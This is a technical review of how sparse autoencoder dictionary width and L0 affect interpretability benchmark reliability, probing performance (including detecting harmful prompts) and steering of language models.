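Wide dictionaries may be less of a disadvantage when software chooses the latents. In the December 2024 results for TopK SAEs, narrow dictionaries did clearly better at low L0 when the software could choose at most 10 latents. When it could choose up to 500, Karvonen and colleagues don't describe narrow dictionaries as better, but they also saw no clear advantage for wide ones.

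### How far the scores can be trusted

SCR has a more serious problem than the number of latents removed. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) audited the benchmark he had helped to build. He scored the same Gemma Scope SAE, with about 65,000 latents, five times with different random seeds, so any variation in its scores was noise. From the standard deviation $s$ of the five scores, he calculated that two single scores must differ by about $3.93\,s$ for the difference to be reliable at the 95% level.

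| Measure | Average score | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|
| RAVEL | 0.706 | 0.004 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.839 | 0.016 |
| Sparse probing, one latent | 0.722 | 0.035 |
| SCR, 10 latents removed | 0.174 | 0.031 |
| SCR, 500 latents removed | 0.351 | 0.086 |
| TPP, 50 latents removed | 0.094 | 0.083 |
| TPP, 500 latents removed | 0.345 | 0.039 |

With 10 latents removed, the SCR scores of two SAEs must differ by 18% of the average for a single run of each to tell them apart. For TPP with 50 latents removed, the scores must differ by 88%. But the width trends in SAEBench appear across several SAE designs and L0 values, so noise alone is unlikely to have produced them.

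However, SCR and TPP also seem to measure the wrong thing at some settings. Chanin scored four SAEs repeatedly while they trained on 1.5 billion tokens. With 500 latents removed, both scores fell as training went on, as if an untrained SAE were better than a trained one. With 10 removed, SCR still fell for two of the four SAEs. He also trained 35 SAEs on artificial activations from *SynthSAEBench* (2026), a benchmark with 16,384 known features. When he removed many latents, SCR tended to be lower for SAEs that had recovered the features better. He concludes that researchers should not use SCR or TPP to evaluate SAEs.

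These tests compared seeds, designs and stages of training rather than widths. SCR may still decline with width, but the decline is no longer good evidence that wide dictionaries separate concepts less cleanly. The increase in absorption has better support. *A is for Absorption* found the same increase with a different version of the test, and the training objective favors absorption. The reliability of the absorption measure is still an open question, though, because Chanin left it out of his audit on the grounds that it diagnoses one specific failure rather than general quality.

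Small differences in score between similar SAEs are especially unreliable. Chanin trained four variants of a Matryoshka SAE, each with three seeds. On several measures, including sparse probing with one latent, the best variant was different for each seed. If a researcher trains only one SAE at each of two nearby widths, the seed could easily determine which width they choose.

### How the best L0 depends on the measure

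Karvonen and colleagues found no L0 that was best on every measure. Automated interpretability scores tended to be better at low values. Scores for loss recovered, RAVEL and TPP improved as L0 increased, and absorption decreased. RAVEL and TPP did best above 400, although most work on SAEs uses values between 20 and 200. Sparse probing and SCR often did best at moderate values. The researchers recommend an L0 of 50 to 150 as a compromise.

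They suggest that a low L0 forces the SAE to combine several concepts in each active latent, which makes the concepts harder to change separately. TPP's higher scores at high L0 are weak evidence, given the problems with that metric. RAVEL's are stronger evidence, because its combined score was among the least noisy in Chanin's audit. A researcher who wants to edit single facts may need a higher L0 than one who wants to read the latents.

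A trade-off between precision and recall may explain why sparse probing works best at a moderate L0. On its artificial data, *SynthSAEBench* found that raising L0 increases recall, the share of true cases a latent detects, but lowers precision, the share of its detections that are correct. F1 is high only when precision and recall are both high. The best SAEs, which had the Matryoshka design, reached an F1 of about 0.88, compared with 0.974 for ordinary classifiers trained directly on the activations.

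Setting L0 too low may do the most damage to latents for common concepts. In the toy experiments in *Sparse but Wrong*, this degraded the latents for frequently active features most. This is another reason to compare widths at several L0 values.

### What a fair comparison of widths needs

Most of the measures depend on L0, so a difference in L0 can easily be mistaken for an effect of width. The invented scores below are for a measure that rises with L0 and falls slightly with width.

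| L0 | 16,384 latents | 65,536 latents | Effect of width |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.60 | 0.58 | −0.02 |
| 80 | 0.66 | 0.64 | −0.02 |
| 160 | 0.72 | 0.70 | −0.02 |

Suppose a researcher trains a narrow and a wide SAE with the same sparsity penalty, and they end up with L0s of 40 and 80. The narrow one scores 0.60 and the wide one 0.64, so the wide one appears better by 0.04, even though wide SAEs score 0.02 lower than narrow ones at any given L0. This is a realistic danger because L0 rose with width when Leask and colleagues trained GPT-2 small SAEs with a fixed penalty.

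Averaging over a range of L0 values doesn't always solve the problem. Suppose the narrow SAEs have L0 values of 40, 80 and 160, the wide ones have 80, 160 and 320, and the researcher averages all scores with an L0 between 40 and 200. The narrow average is 0.66 and the wide average, which excludes the SAE at 320, is 0.67, so width again appears to help. Karvonen and colleagues average over the same range in their main plot of width, and warn that L0 values are distributed differently across designs. In an appendix they compare 16,000 with 65,000 latents at each L0 separately, which is safer. They recommend training several SAEs with L0 values between 20 and 200 to evaluate a new method, and the same advice suits a comparison of widths.

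Besides L0, the comparison has to specify whether the widths share the same number of training tokens or the same amount of training computation. With equal tokens, as in SAEBench, a dictionary of 65,536 latents uses about 16 times as much training computation as one of 4,096. With equal computation, the narrow dictionary could train on 8 billion tokens instead of 500 million, though it might not gain much from the extra text. When Karvonen and colleagues scored SAEs with 16,000 latents at several points in training, many measures had reached most of their final value after 50 million tokens. They caution that larger dictionaries may benefit more from longer training. Equal tokens may therefore put wide dictionaries at a disadvantage, and equal computation would give them less text than narrow ones.

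Results from one model or layer may not hold in another. On Pythia-160M, the reconstruction trends matched those on Gemma 2 2B, but results on the measures that use labelled concepts differed substantially. Karvonen and colleagues think that the smaller model represents professions, spelling and similar concepts less well. In the December 2024 results for Gemma 2 2B, wider dictionaries were consistently worse at sparse probing in early layers, while results in later layers were mixed.

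Researchers who work with a single dictionary can at least repeat their main result on another one, but if they choose it after seeing the results, they may pick one that happens to agree. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, avoided this by fixing a selection rule in advance. They studied whether steering with a latent whose activity predicts the model's answer also changes that answer. For each model, they selected an alternative SAE trained on the same activations, with a different width and the nearest available L0. They accepted it only if it left at most half of the variance in the activations unexplained, and at most twice as much as the original SAE did.

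The rule excluded GPT-2's alternative SAE, which left 73% of the variance unexplained, compared with 14% for the original. It accepted alternatives for Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. The two Gemma 2 2B SAEs had about 16,000 and 32,000 latents, with L0 values of 41 and 40. The two Gemma 2 9B SAEs had about 131,000 and 16,000 latents, with L0 values of 32 and 35. Guo and colleagues compared the effect of steering each latent, estimated from the model's gradients, with the effect a linear probe would predict from the latent's activity. For both SAEs in all three models, the median steering effect was less than 1% of the predicted effect, and the two effects had opposite signs for 30% to 42% of the latents tested.

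This agreement makes it unlikely that the mismatch is a quirk of one dictionary or one width. But each model had only one alternative SAE, and the pair could differ in ways other than width. If the two SAEs' results had disagreed, Guo and colleagues would have needed several SAEs at each width to tell whether width was the cause.

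## Probing: finding latents that detect a known concept

A probe is a small classifier that detects some property of a text, such as whether it is spam, from a language model's activations. The usual kind, a linear probe, computes a weighted sum of all the entries of the activation vector and needs no SAE. An SAE probe uses latents instead, so a person can interpret what it relies on. Probes are trained and scored on labelled examples, which makes it easy to compare SAEs of different widths on the same task.

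### How k-sparse probing works

In *k*-sparse probing, the classifier may use only $k$ latents. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, begin by running the model on labelled texts and keeping the activation at the last token of each, when the model has read the whole text. The SAE's encoder turns each activation into one value per latent. For each latent $i$, they then compare its average value on texts that have the property, $\bar z_i^{+}$, with its average on texts that don't, $\bar z_i^{-}$:

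$$\Delta_i = \left|\, \bar z_i^{+} - \bar z_i^{-} \right|.$$

They keep the $k$ latents with the largest differences and fit a logistic regression, which converts a weighted sum of those latents into a probability. They score the probe by its AUC, the chance that it ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. Guessing scores 0.5, and a perfect probe scores 1.

The latent with the largest difference in average activation between positive and negative texts isn't always the best detector. For example, a latent that fires with a strength of 20 on a tenth of the positive texts averages 2.0 across them, so it outranks one that fires with a strength of 2 on nine tenths of them, which averages 1.8. Kantamneni and colleagues therefore tested the top 128 latents one at a time to find the best one for each dataset.

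The best width may depend on $k$. Suppose a narrow dictionary has one latent for sport, which fires on 90% of sports texts and wrongly on 10% of other texts. A wider dictionary has split it into ten latents for ten equally common sports, and each fires on every text about its own sport and on nothing else. If a probe only registers whether any of its latents fires, its AUC is $(1 + r - f)/2$, where $r$ is the share of positive texts it catches and $f$ is the share of negative texts it wrongly flags. These invented dictionaries would score as follows:

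| Relevant latents the probe may use | Narrow dictionary | Wide dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.55 |
| 5 | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 1.00 |

The narrow dictionary is the better choice here for reading a single latent, but a classifier that can use ten latents does better with the wide one. For a more specific concept, such as tennis, the wide dictionary would be better even with one latent. This may be why the effect of width varied so much across the eight datasets where Leask and colleagues tested single latents.

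### Scores at different widths

Gao and colleagues found in 2024 that their probe score, based on 61 yes-or-no datasets, generally improved as their SAEs grew, although they called the measure "quite noisy". Karvonen and colleagues quote that remark in SAEBench because they had the same trouble. They tested probes with one, two and five latents, and the scores fell in a narrow range whatever the SAE's width, design or L0. For every SAE, probes on the latents did clearly better than probes on the same number of raw entries of the residual stream. Chanin estimates that the one-latent scores of two SAEs must differ by about 0.035 for a single run of each to tell them apart, so small effects of width would be hard to detect.

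When probes used a single latent, the best SAEs in the SAEBench suite were ReLU SAEs with 65,000 latents, the largest width trained, and an L0 above 200. This result is weak evidence for wide dictionaries because the L0 was also higher than most researchers use, and other designs beat ReLU SAEs on five of the eight measures.

Kantamneni and colleagues tested more concepts and a larger range of widths. They collected 113 datasets, each with a yes-or-no question. Some questions are simple, such as whether a text contains the phrase "living room" or whether a piece of code is in a particular programming language. Others are hard even for ordinary probes, such as whether a headline ran on the front page or whether one sentence logically implies another. The main experiments used layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, where ordinary probes worked best. They used the Gemma Scope SAEs available for that layer,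 which have widths from about 16,000 to a million latents.

With 1,024 training examples per dataset, or as many as the dataset had, width made almost no difference. Narrower SAEs scored slightly higher on average across the datasets, values of $k$ and available L0 values. Raising L0 or $k$ helped more. For the rest of the study, the researchers kept the SAE with the highest L0 at each of three widths (about 16,000, 131,000 and a million latents) and used probes with 16 or 128 latents.

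A flat average doesn't rule out the pattern in the sport example. If narrow dictionaries did better with one latent and wide ones with 128, averaging over $k$ would hide both effects. The average could also hide differences between broad and specific concepts. The result does show that someone who probes for many different concepts shouldn't expect to gain much from a wider dictionary, even though it reconstructs activations better. Subhash Kantamneni and Josh Engels suggest in *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing* that reconstruction loss may be a poor guide to performance on such tasks.

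### When the L0 is wrong

A probe may do badly because its SAE's L0 is too low, which a wider dictionary won't necessarily fix. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso traced this problem in a toy model with five features, two of which were active on average. The first feature tended to appear with each of the other four. An SAE with five latents and an L0 of 2 learned all five features exactly. When they started a second SAE from this correct solution and trained it with an L0 of 1.8, the latents for the other four features each gained a positive component of the first feature. When the correlations were negative, that component was negative too.

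This form of feature hedging happened because the SAE couldn't activate enough latents at once, even though its dictionary was wide enough to have one for every feature. When the SAE has to leave out a feature that is present, it can reduce the error by mixing part of that feature into a latent that does fire. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso expect negative mixing to be common in language models because most concepts rarely occur together. For example, a latent for French poetry could contain a negative component for Harry Potter, which would add noise to any probe that used the latent.

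Training favors this mixing because it lowers reconstruction error. In the larger toy model, with 50 features and 11 active on average, an SAE trained with an L0 of 5 had a squared error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for a dictionary of the true features limited to the same L0. A researcher who chose between the two by reconstruction error would therefore reject the dictionary of true features.

Since the right L0 for a language model is unknown, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso propose a way to estimate it. For an activation $x_j$ and a latent with decoder direction $d_i$, they compute the projection

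$$p_{j,i} = (x_j - b_{\text{dec}}) \cdot d_i.$$

Most latents are unrelated to a given token, so in a correct dictionary most projections should be near zero. If latents contain pieces of other features, more projections will be large. The researchers sort the projections from a batch of $b$ activations from largest to smallest and record the one at position $n \times b$, with $n$ set to about half the width. They repeat this for SAEs with different L0 values and look for the lowest result. In the larger toy model, the lowest result was at an L0 of 11, where the SAE had recovered the true features.

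They then trained SAEs with 32,768 latents on layer 5 of Gemma 2 2B and layer 7 of Llama 3.2 1B, and scored them on the probing tasks from Kantamneni and colleagues. In both models, probes did best at an L0 of around 200. The projection measure rose sharply just below that value, but on Gemma it stayed almost flat over a long range above it. The measure is therefore more useful for detecting an L0 that is too low than for choosing an exact one, and it requires training a series of SAEs.

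The correct L0 may differ between latents. At an L0 of 750 on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, some latents in a BatchTopK SAE seemed to have become cleaner and others more mixed. JumpReLU SAEs performed much better at probing than BatchTopK SAEs at high L0, perhaps because JumpReLU thresholds can differ between latents.

Many public SAEs have an L0 below 100, even on large models, so anyone whose probe performs poorly should try a higher L0 at the same width before training a wider SAE. Gemma Scope makes this easy because it includes SAEs with several L0 values at the same width. For example, the 131,000-latent SAEs that Kantamneni and colleagues used included one with an L0 of 114 and another with 193. But the language-model experiments in *Sparse but Wrong* used a single width, so they can't show whether the best L0 changes with width.

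### Comparison with linear probes

A latent's value before thresholding is a weighted sum of the activation's entries plus a bias. A linear probe can learn the same weights, or better ones, so with plenty of labelled data a single latent is unlikely to beat a linear probe at any dictionary width. The SAE could still help when labels are few or unreliable, or when the texts change after training, because it has already learned directions that might correspond to real concepts.

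Kantamneni and colleagues tested all of these conditions. They compared SAE probes with five ordinary methods, including logistic regression on the raw activations and small neural networks. For each dataset, they chose whichever of the five had the best AUC on validation data and recorded its AUC on separate test data. Then they added SAE probes to the candidates and chose again. If SAE probes are a useful addition, the average test AUC should be higher the second time.

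With ample, balanced data, this procedure selected an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 datasets, and the average test AUC fell slightly. The researchers then reduced the training set to as few as two examples, varied the share of positive examples from 5% to 95%, and, in another test, mislabeled up to half of the training examples. In the label-noise test, they compared logistic regression directly with a 128-latent probe on the 16,000-latent SAE, because mislabeled validation data is unreliable for choosing a method. SAE probes gave no meaningful average improvement in any of these conditions.

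On average, SAE probes did worse than ordinary probes at all three widths. The selection procedure may be slightly unfair to SAEs, since adding candidates makes it more likely that one scores best on the validation data by chance. But the researchers also compared the best SAE probe directly with the best ordinary method, and the SAE probe still did worse, even though they had used test results to decide which SAEs to keep, which if anything favours the SAEs. A smaller replication on Llama 3.1 8B, with a single SAE of about 128,000 latents, also found no advantage for SAE probes.

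Kantamneni and colleagues compared SAE probes with ordinary last-token probes on 60 datasets. SAE probes that were also limited to the last token won on 2.2% of the datasets. Using each latent's highest value anywhere in the text raised this share to 19.6%, but it fell to 8.7% when the ordinary probes could learn which tokens to attend to.

Detectors in a wide dictionary can be very specialised. In a 131,000-latent SAE, one latent detected the phrase "living room" almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.999. When the researchers translated the test texts into French, its AUC fell to 0.64 because it didn't fire on the French phrase. A narrower dictionary might have had one latent for the phrase in several languages, or none, but the researchers didn't look for one at other widths.

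The other latent came from the million-latent SAE and fired on ungrammatical sentences. Its predictions often differed from the labels in CoLA, a standard dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical English. A vote among three language models on 1,000 of the sentences differed from a quarter of the labels. On those sentences, the latent matched the vote more often than a 128-latent probe, which matched it considerably more often than a linear probe. This may be because a classifier that uses one latent has few parameters with which to fit wrong labels. On the full set, though, the latent and the two probes had about the same accuracy, and logistic regression could also find mislabelled sentences. The latent was useful and came from a very wide dictionary, but one example can't show that the dictionary had to be so wide.

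### Detecting harmful requests

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported similar results in 2025 on a practical task, detecting prompts that ask for something harmful. Some of these prompts contained jailbreaks, which are wordings designed to get around a model's safety training. The researchers trained probes on 4,046 prompts for the chat version of Gemma 2 9B and tested them on 3,850 prompts from other datasets, with jailbreaks that were not in the training data. Some test prompts looked harmful but weren't, such as a request to repeat a dangerous question in capital letters.

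Linear probes were nearly perfect on both the training distribution and the new jailbreaks. No single latent could fit even the training data well. Probes with about 20 latents fit the training data and did well on similar prompts, but did noticeably worse than linear probes on the new jailbreaks. The researchers had expected sparse probes to do better on these, because a few interpretable latents should have less opportunity to pick up accidental patterns in the training data.

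One possible cause was that the SAEs had been trained on ordinary text, which didn't include the model's side of a conversation. Further training on chats closed about half of the gap, and training new SAEs entirely on chats did no better. Linear probes trained on the SAE's reconstruction also did worse than those trained on the original activations, so the SAE was losing some information about harmful intent. A wider dictionary might lose less, since it reconstructs activations better. Smith and colleagues didn't report a comparison of widths, so their results don't show that width was irrelevant on this task.

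The SAEs did help clean the training data. One of the latents that best separated harmful from harmless prompts appeared to detect question marks, and the researchers realised that only the harmless set contained questions. They corrected the data for both kinds of probe, so the linear probes' success may be partly due to the SAEs. They still concluded that SAEs were unlikely to transform interpretability and gave basic research on them a lower priority.

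Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, objected to judging SAEs by these results. He argued that even if an SAE decomposed activations perfectly into concepts people understand, a sparse probe might generalise no better than a linear one. He thought the experiment tested whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on only a few concepts. Neel Nanda, a DeepMind researcher who worked on the experiment, replied that he would have accepted slightly worse SAE probes, but that such a gap suggested the SAEs had failed to find the right concept. Nanda's argument is strongest for the single-latent result. If the model represents harmful intent as one concept, a good dictionary should have a latent that at least fits the training data. But the model may have no such concept, in which case a linear probe can still work by combining many related ones.

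Marks would prefer to test the manual procedure that SAEBench's SCR measure automates, in which a person decides which latents the classifier may use. The manual procedure could remove an unwanted cue without labelled examples of it. But it needs latents that a person can recognise, and a width that works well for a 128-latent classifier may not be the best width for producing them.

*Position* (2025), a paper on using SAEs to discover unknown concepts, goes further and argues that the negative results come from tasks where the concept is known in advance. In probing, the researcher starts with a concept and looks for latents that detect it, whereas discovery means finding the concepts themselves, such as those that predict a health outcome or bias a model's answers. The paper argues that SAEs can be valuable for discovery even if linear probes are better at detecting known concepts.

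If that is right, probing scores are a poor basis for choosing the width of a dictionary meant for discovery. Karvonen and colleagues point out that tests based on labelled concepts examine only a fraction of an SAE's latents. Kantamneni and colleagues used 113 datasets and 128 latents for each, so their probes could use at most 14,464 different latents from one dictionary. That is 88% of a dictionary with 16,384 latents but only about 1.4% of one with a million.

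## Steering and removing concepts

Steering changes a model's activations as it generates text in order to change the text, whereas a probe only reads them. For example, a researcher might strengthen a latent for baseball, ask for a poem and see whether baseball comes up. Removal suppresses a concept so that the model stops using it. Both tasks need latents that influence the model's output, and the results of Guo and colleagues suggest that latents that detect a concept well often don't.

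### The arithmetic of steering

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, use a procedure from Anthropic's earlier work on Claude 3 Sonnet. They encode an activation $x$, clamp one latent (set it to a chosen value $c$) and decode the result. Because the reconstruction $\hat{x}$ is imperfect, they then add back the error, $x - \hat{x}$, to keep whatever the SAE failed to capture. They do this at every token. The decoder only adds up directions, so the steps reduce to

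$$x' = x + (c - f_i(x))\,d_i,$$

where $f_i(x)$ is the latent's original value and $d_i$ is its decoder direction. If the latent had a value of 2 and the researcher clamps it to 100, the edit adds 98 times its direction. All other latents cancel out. Many studies use a simpler version that adds a fixed multiple of the direction, $x' = x + \alpha d_i$, whatever the latent's original value.

Better reconstruction is the most reliable benefit of a wide dictionary, but it doesn't directly help steering, because the researcher adds the reconstruction error back however large it is. Width can affect steering only through the directions the dictionary offers and how easily someone can find the right one.

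Narrow and wide dictionaries may differ in how broad their directions are. Suppose again that a wide dictionary has split sport into ten latents, this time with the directions $(s + t_i)/\sqrt{2}$, where $s$ is what the sports share, $t_i$ is what is particular to one sport, and all these vectors are orthogonal and have length 1. Steering with the tennis latent pushes the model equally towards sport in general and towards tennis. Adding all ten directions gives $(10s + t_1 + \dots + t_{10})/\sqrt{2}$. Before the division, the particular parts have a combined length of $\sqrt{10}$, so the push towards sport in general is about 3.2 times as strong as the rest. A researcher can therefore get a broad direction from a wide dictionary too, but only by finding enough of the right latents.

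Width could also change the side effects of steering. In a narrow dictionary, steering with a hedged latent also pushes the model towards the other concepts mixed into it. A direction in a wide dictionary may also combine several concepts, as the Einstein latent seemed to do. It isn't clear from theory which of these does more harm.

### AxBench and the choice of latents

The best-known test of steering went badly for SAEs. Wu and colleagues introduced the benchmark AxBench in 2025 and concluded that even simple baselines outperform SAEs. The most effective method was to ask for the concept in the prompt. Another baseline that beat SAEs was LoRA, which trains a small set of extra weights. A language model rates each steered text 0, 1 or 2 for fluency ($F$), for following the instruction ($I$) and for including the concept ($C$). The score is the harmonic mean,

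$$\frac{3}{1/F + 1/I + 1/C},$$

and it is zero if any of the three ratings is zero. In one of Jørgensen and Hansen's examples, they steered a model with a latent for alcohol and asked how to say "good evening" in French. It answered correctly, then added a warning to drink responsibly, and scored 1.5. With a latent for China, the model answered a question about sights in Montgomery, Alabama with a guide to Beijing. It scored zero because it had ignored the instruction.

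Jørgensen and Hansen argue that AxBench underestimated SAEs. Its results came from high-L0 SAEs whose latents already had machine-written labels on Neuronpedia. Jørgensen and Hansen instead labelled latents with the tags that users give their posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer forums. They counted a latent as detecting a tag in a post if the share of the post's tokens on which it fired passed a threshold. They scored each pair of latent and tag with a version of F1 adjusted to make rare and common tags comparable. They then dropped tags with too few posts and latents with little apparent effect on the output, and kept the 50 best pairs.

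They tested the selected latents on the chat version of Gemma 2 9B, using Gemma Scope SAEs with about 131,000 latents and an L0 of 11 at layer 17 and 10 at layer 32. On several forums, steering scored about as well as LoRA had in AxBench. It still scored below prompting overall, but most of the gap disappeared when they compared only the ratings for including the concept. The gap therefore came mainly from lower ratings for fluency and following instructions, which fits their description of steering as "controlled damage" to the model.

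The comparison with LoRA is uneven. The LoRA score came from AxBench's own concepts, while the SAE scores came from tags, which are often simple words such as "baseball". Prompting scored higher with the tags than with AxBench's concepts, so LoRA might have too. Jørgensen and Hansen also chose a separate steering strength for each latent, whereas Wu and colleagues used one strength for all. With the same method, Jørgensen and Hansen failed to steer Llama 3.1 8B well using public SAEs.

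However, one of their checks separates the choice of latents from the labels. They compared the latents their method had selected with randomly chosen ones, using the original Neuronpedia labels for both, and the selected latents steered better. Switching to SAEs with a higher L0 made little difference, so steering may not require a very low L0.

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, measured the effect of selection in many more dictionaries. They trained 90 SAEs on three models, with five designs and six L0 values from about 50 to 820. For each SAE, they sampled 100 latents with machine-written descriptions and scored the steering with AxBench's method. They then looked for latents that strongly affect the model's confidence in its next token, which they computed as

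$$C_k = -\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} \log p_j,$$

where $p_1, \dots, p_k$ are the probabilities of the $k$ likeliest tokens. They amplified one latent at a time, ranked the latents by how much $C_k$ changed in either direction, and kept the best-steering subset for each SAE. They compared this with the output score, an earlier measure of a latent's effect on the model's output.

| Model | No selection | Selected by output score | Selected by change in confidence |
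|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.133 | 0.233 | 0.328 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 0.171 | 0.292 | 0.399 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.142 | 0.255 | 0.289 |

Selecting by change in confidence more than doubled the average score in every model, although the scores remained far below the maximum of 2. The gain may be somewhat inflated, because the researchers used steering results to decide which subset to keep. All 90 SAEs had about 16,000 latents, so the study provides evidence about L0 and design but not about width.

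SAEBench found that automated interpretability scores rise with width, but this is weak evidence that wide dictionaries steer better. Wang and colleagues found a rank correlation of only 0.30 between an SAE's interpretability and its steering score. The correlation was 0.54 at an L0 of about 50 and slightly negative, though not reliably so, at 520 and 820. An SAE's interpretability also did not predict how much it gained from selection.

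When a concept is spread over many latents, the researcher has to select a group. Existing methods typically rank latents by how differently they behave on texts with and without the desired property, then add together the directions of the top-ranked ones. In *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection*, Liu, Wang and Zou (2026) found that this misses useful latents. On Gemma 2 2B and Llama 2 7B, success stopped improving steadily as the group grew from 100 latents to 1,500. They suggested that feature splitting leaves some of a concept's latents far down the ranking, and replaced part of each group with latents whose directions were close to those of the top-ranked ones.

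Liu and colleagues tried to make Gemma 2 2B less toxic and succeeded in 68.6% of attempts using latents chosen by a standard ranking. Using ten times as many latents reduced this to 66.2%, while adding close neighbours raised it to 70.2%. Adding latents chosen at random from the same pool gave 67.0%. The gains are small, but they suggest that which latents a researcher adds matters more than how many. The study didn't compare widths, but we can infer from feature splitting that this selection problem would be worse in a wider dictionary.

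### Direct comparisons of width

Selection can double a steering score at a fixed width, so a fair comparison of widths has to select latents from each dictionary in the same way. Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026) did this in *Look Before You Steer*, using Gemma Scope SAEs with 16,384 and 65,536 latents at layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B. From each SAE, they kept 100 latents that fired more often on safety-related prompts than on neutral ones and that affected the output. They then added increasing multiples of each latent's direction until the model's refusal rate on 100 prompts rose by ten percentage points.

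| | 16,384 latents | 65,536 latents |
|---|---|---|
| Latents that never reached the threshold | 12% | 11% |
| Average multiple needed by the others | 3.39 | 3.39 |
| Median multiple needed by the others | 3 | 3 |
| Average similarity to the 50 nearest directions | 0.19 | 0.32 |

Khan and colleagues found that a fourfold increase in width made no visible difference to the steering strength they needed. The test could have missed a modest difference, since the only multiples they tried between 1 and 10 were 2, 3 and 5, and their automatic check for refusals caught only 57.5% of them. The test also covered only one behaviour at one layer, and they didn't measure side effects.

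The last row of the table is important because the same study found that latents with many close neighbours need a smaller push. Within each dictionary, the researchers computed each latent's neighbour density, defined as its average cosine similarity to the 50 nearest decoder directions. The rank correlation between density and the required multiple was −0.29 in the narrower SAE, −0.44 in the wider one, and −0.55 in a 16,384-latent SAE on Gemma 2 9B. Their explanation is that adding one direction also pushes along similar ones, which helps the model reach the threshold if those neighbours also promote refusal. In one group of 73 latents, the neighbours of easily steered latents were about 3.4 times as closely aligned with refusal as the neighbours of hard-to-steer ones.

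Wider dictionaries have more crowded directions, but the direct comparison doesn't show that they are easier to steer with. Average neighbour density rose from 0.19 to 0.32, while the average push stayed the same. Khan and colleagues conclude that what matters is a latent's density relative to other latents in the same dictionary. Neighbour density can therefore help someone choose among latents, but not choose a width. Its use for choosing latents is also limited, since on Qwen3 8B it didn't predict how large a push the responsive latents needed.

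Crowding may also increase the side effects of steering. Duan (2026), in *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, steered with 300 latents in each of four models and measured what else changed. In GPT-2 small, steering with latents that had close neighbours tended to disturb more latents at a later layer, with a rank correlation of 0.47. A latent that is easy to steer with may therefore be a poor choice if the researcher wants to change only one thing, though no one has measured both ease of steering and side effects on the same latents.

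Duan mainly wanted to predict side effects from properties that a researcher can compute before steering, such as how crowded a latent's direction is, which latents fire with it, and its direct effect on the output vocabulary. To test whether the predictions also hold at a different width, he repeated the Llama 3.1 8B experiment with SAEs of about 128,000 latents instead of 32,000, keeping the model, layers, text, number of latents steered and intervention the same. Both times, he added each latent's direction once, with $\alpha = 1$, at the last token of 48-token passages.

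Duan measured two kinds of side effect. Stability is the average absolute cosine similarity between a latent's effect on the model's output scores in one passage and its average effect across passages. It is 1 if the latent always changes the scores along the same line. Collateral spread is the number of frequently active latents at a later layer that change by more than 0.05, divided by the size of the effect on the output. He then used a regression on the measured latents to rank new ones from clean to messy, and steered with 25 from each end of the ranking on fresh passages.

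| | 32,000 latents | 128,000 latents |
|---|---|---|
| Gain in rank correlation over predicting from firing frequency | 0.45 | 0.42 |
| Gain over predicting from activation strength | 0.39 | 0.27 |
| Stability, predicted clean and messy | 0.220 and 0.212 | 0.260 and 0.222 |
| Collateral spread, predicted clean and messy | 0.209 and 0.281 | 0.248 and 0.293 |

Side effects remained predictable in the wider dictionary (128,000 latents), but the predictions were less useful for choosing latents. In the narrower dictionary, latents predicted to be clean had reliably less collateral spread than those predicted to be messy ($p = 0.0001$), while in the wider one the difference was smaller and could have been chance ($p = 0.09$). Ranking the wider dictionary's latents only by their direct effect on the vocabulary did reveal a difference in stability ($p = 0.01$), but this was the best of six comparisons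 at that width and wouldn't survive a correction for multiple comparisons. With only 25 latents in each group, the weaker result in the wider dictionary doesn't show that screening gets harder as dictionaries grow.

This experiment tested how well side effects can be predicted. Its figures for collateral spread don't show which width has fewer side effects, because Duan also changed the width of the SAE used to measure changes at the later layer. Counts of disturbed latents aren't directly comparable between different SAEs.

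Stability is easier to compare, since it depends on the model's output. Duan reports it for six groups of latents at each width, a clean and a messy group for each of three ways of ranking. The average across these groups was 0.21 with 32,000 latents and 0.24 with 128,000. This might mean latents in the wider dictionary have slightly more consistent effects, but the groups probably overlap, and Duan did not test the difference. The push was also so weak that it barely changed the model's predictions. Steering strong enough to alter a text could have quite different side effects.

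### Steering with a dictionary that shrank in training

Some evidence appears to favour smaller dictionaries. In *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, Jedryszek and Crook (2026) trained TopK SAEs with 16,384 latents and an L0 of 40 on Pythia-70M, a very small language model. Adding a penalty on the squares of the SAE's weights shrank most latents to nothing. It left 1,699 alive by a test that compares encoder and decoder weights, compared with all 16,384 without the penalty. About 35% of the surviving latents reappeared when the researchers trained again with other random seeds, compared with under 2% without the penalty.

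Jedryszek and Crook sampled 300 live latents from each SAE and had a language model describe them. They steered with each described latent on three prompts, and another language model judged whether the text had moved towards the description. The success rate was 13.0% with the penalty and 6.3% without it.

These rates leave out latents for which the language model couldn't produce a valid description. The ordinary SAE had none of these, but the penalised one had 115. If those 115 count as failures, the penalised SAE's success rate falls from 13.0% to 8.0%, and the remaining difference from the ordinary SAE's 6.3% could easily be chance. The higher rate is the right one for a researcher who would ignore latents without a description anyway, but the lower one is better for judging the whole dictionary.

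It is also unclear whether the smaller number of latents caused the improvement. Jedryszek and Crook suspect that much of the benefit comes from finding a suitable dictionary size, and suggest that pruning removes redundant directions that interfere with steering. But they steered by adding a single direction to the activation, so the other latents did not affect the edit. A smaller dictionary could help only if training gave the surviving latents better directions, or if the poor latents died and were no longer in the sample. Separating the effect of size from that of the penalty would require training an ordinary SAE with about 1,700 latents, which they left to future work. It is therefore only an inference that this result favours narrow dictionaries.

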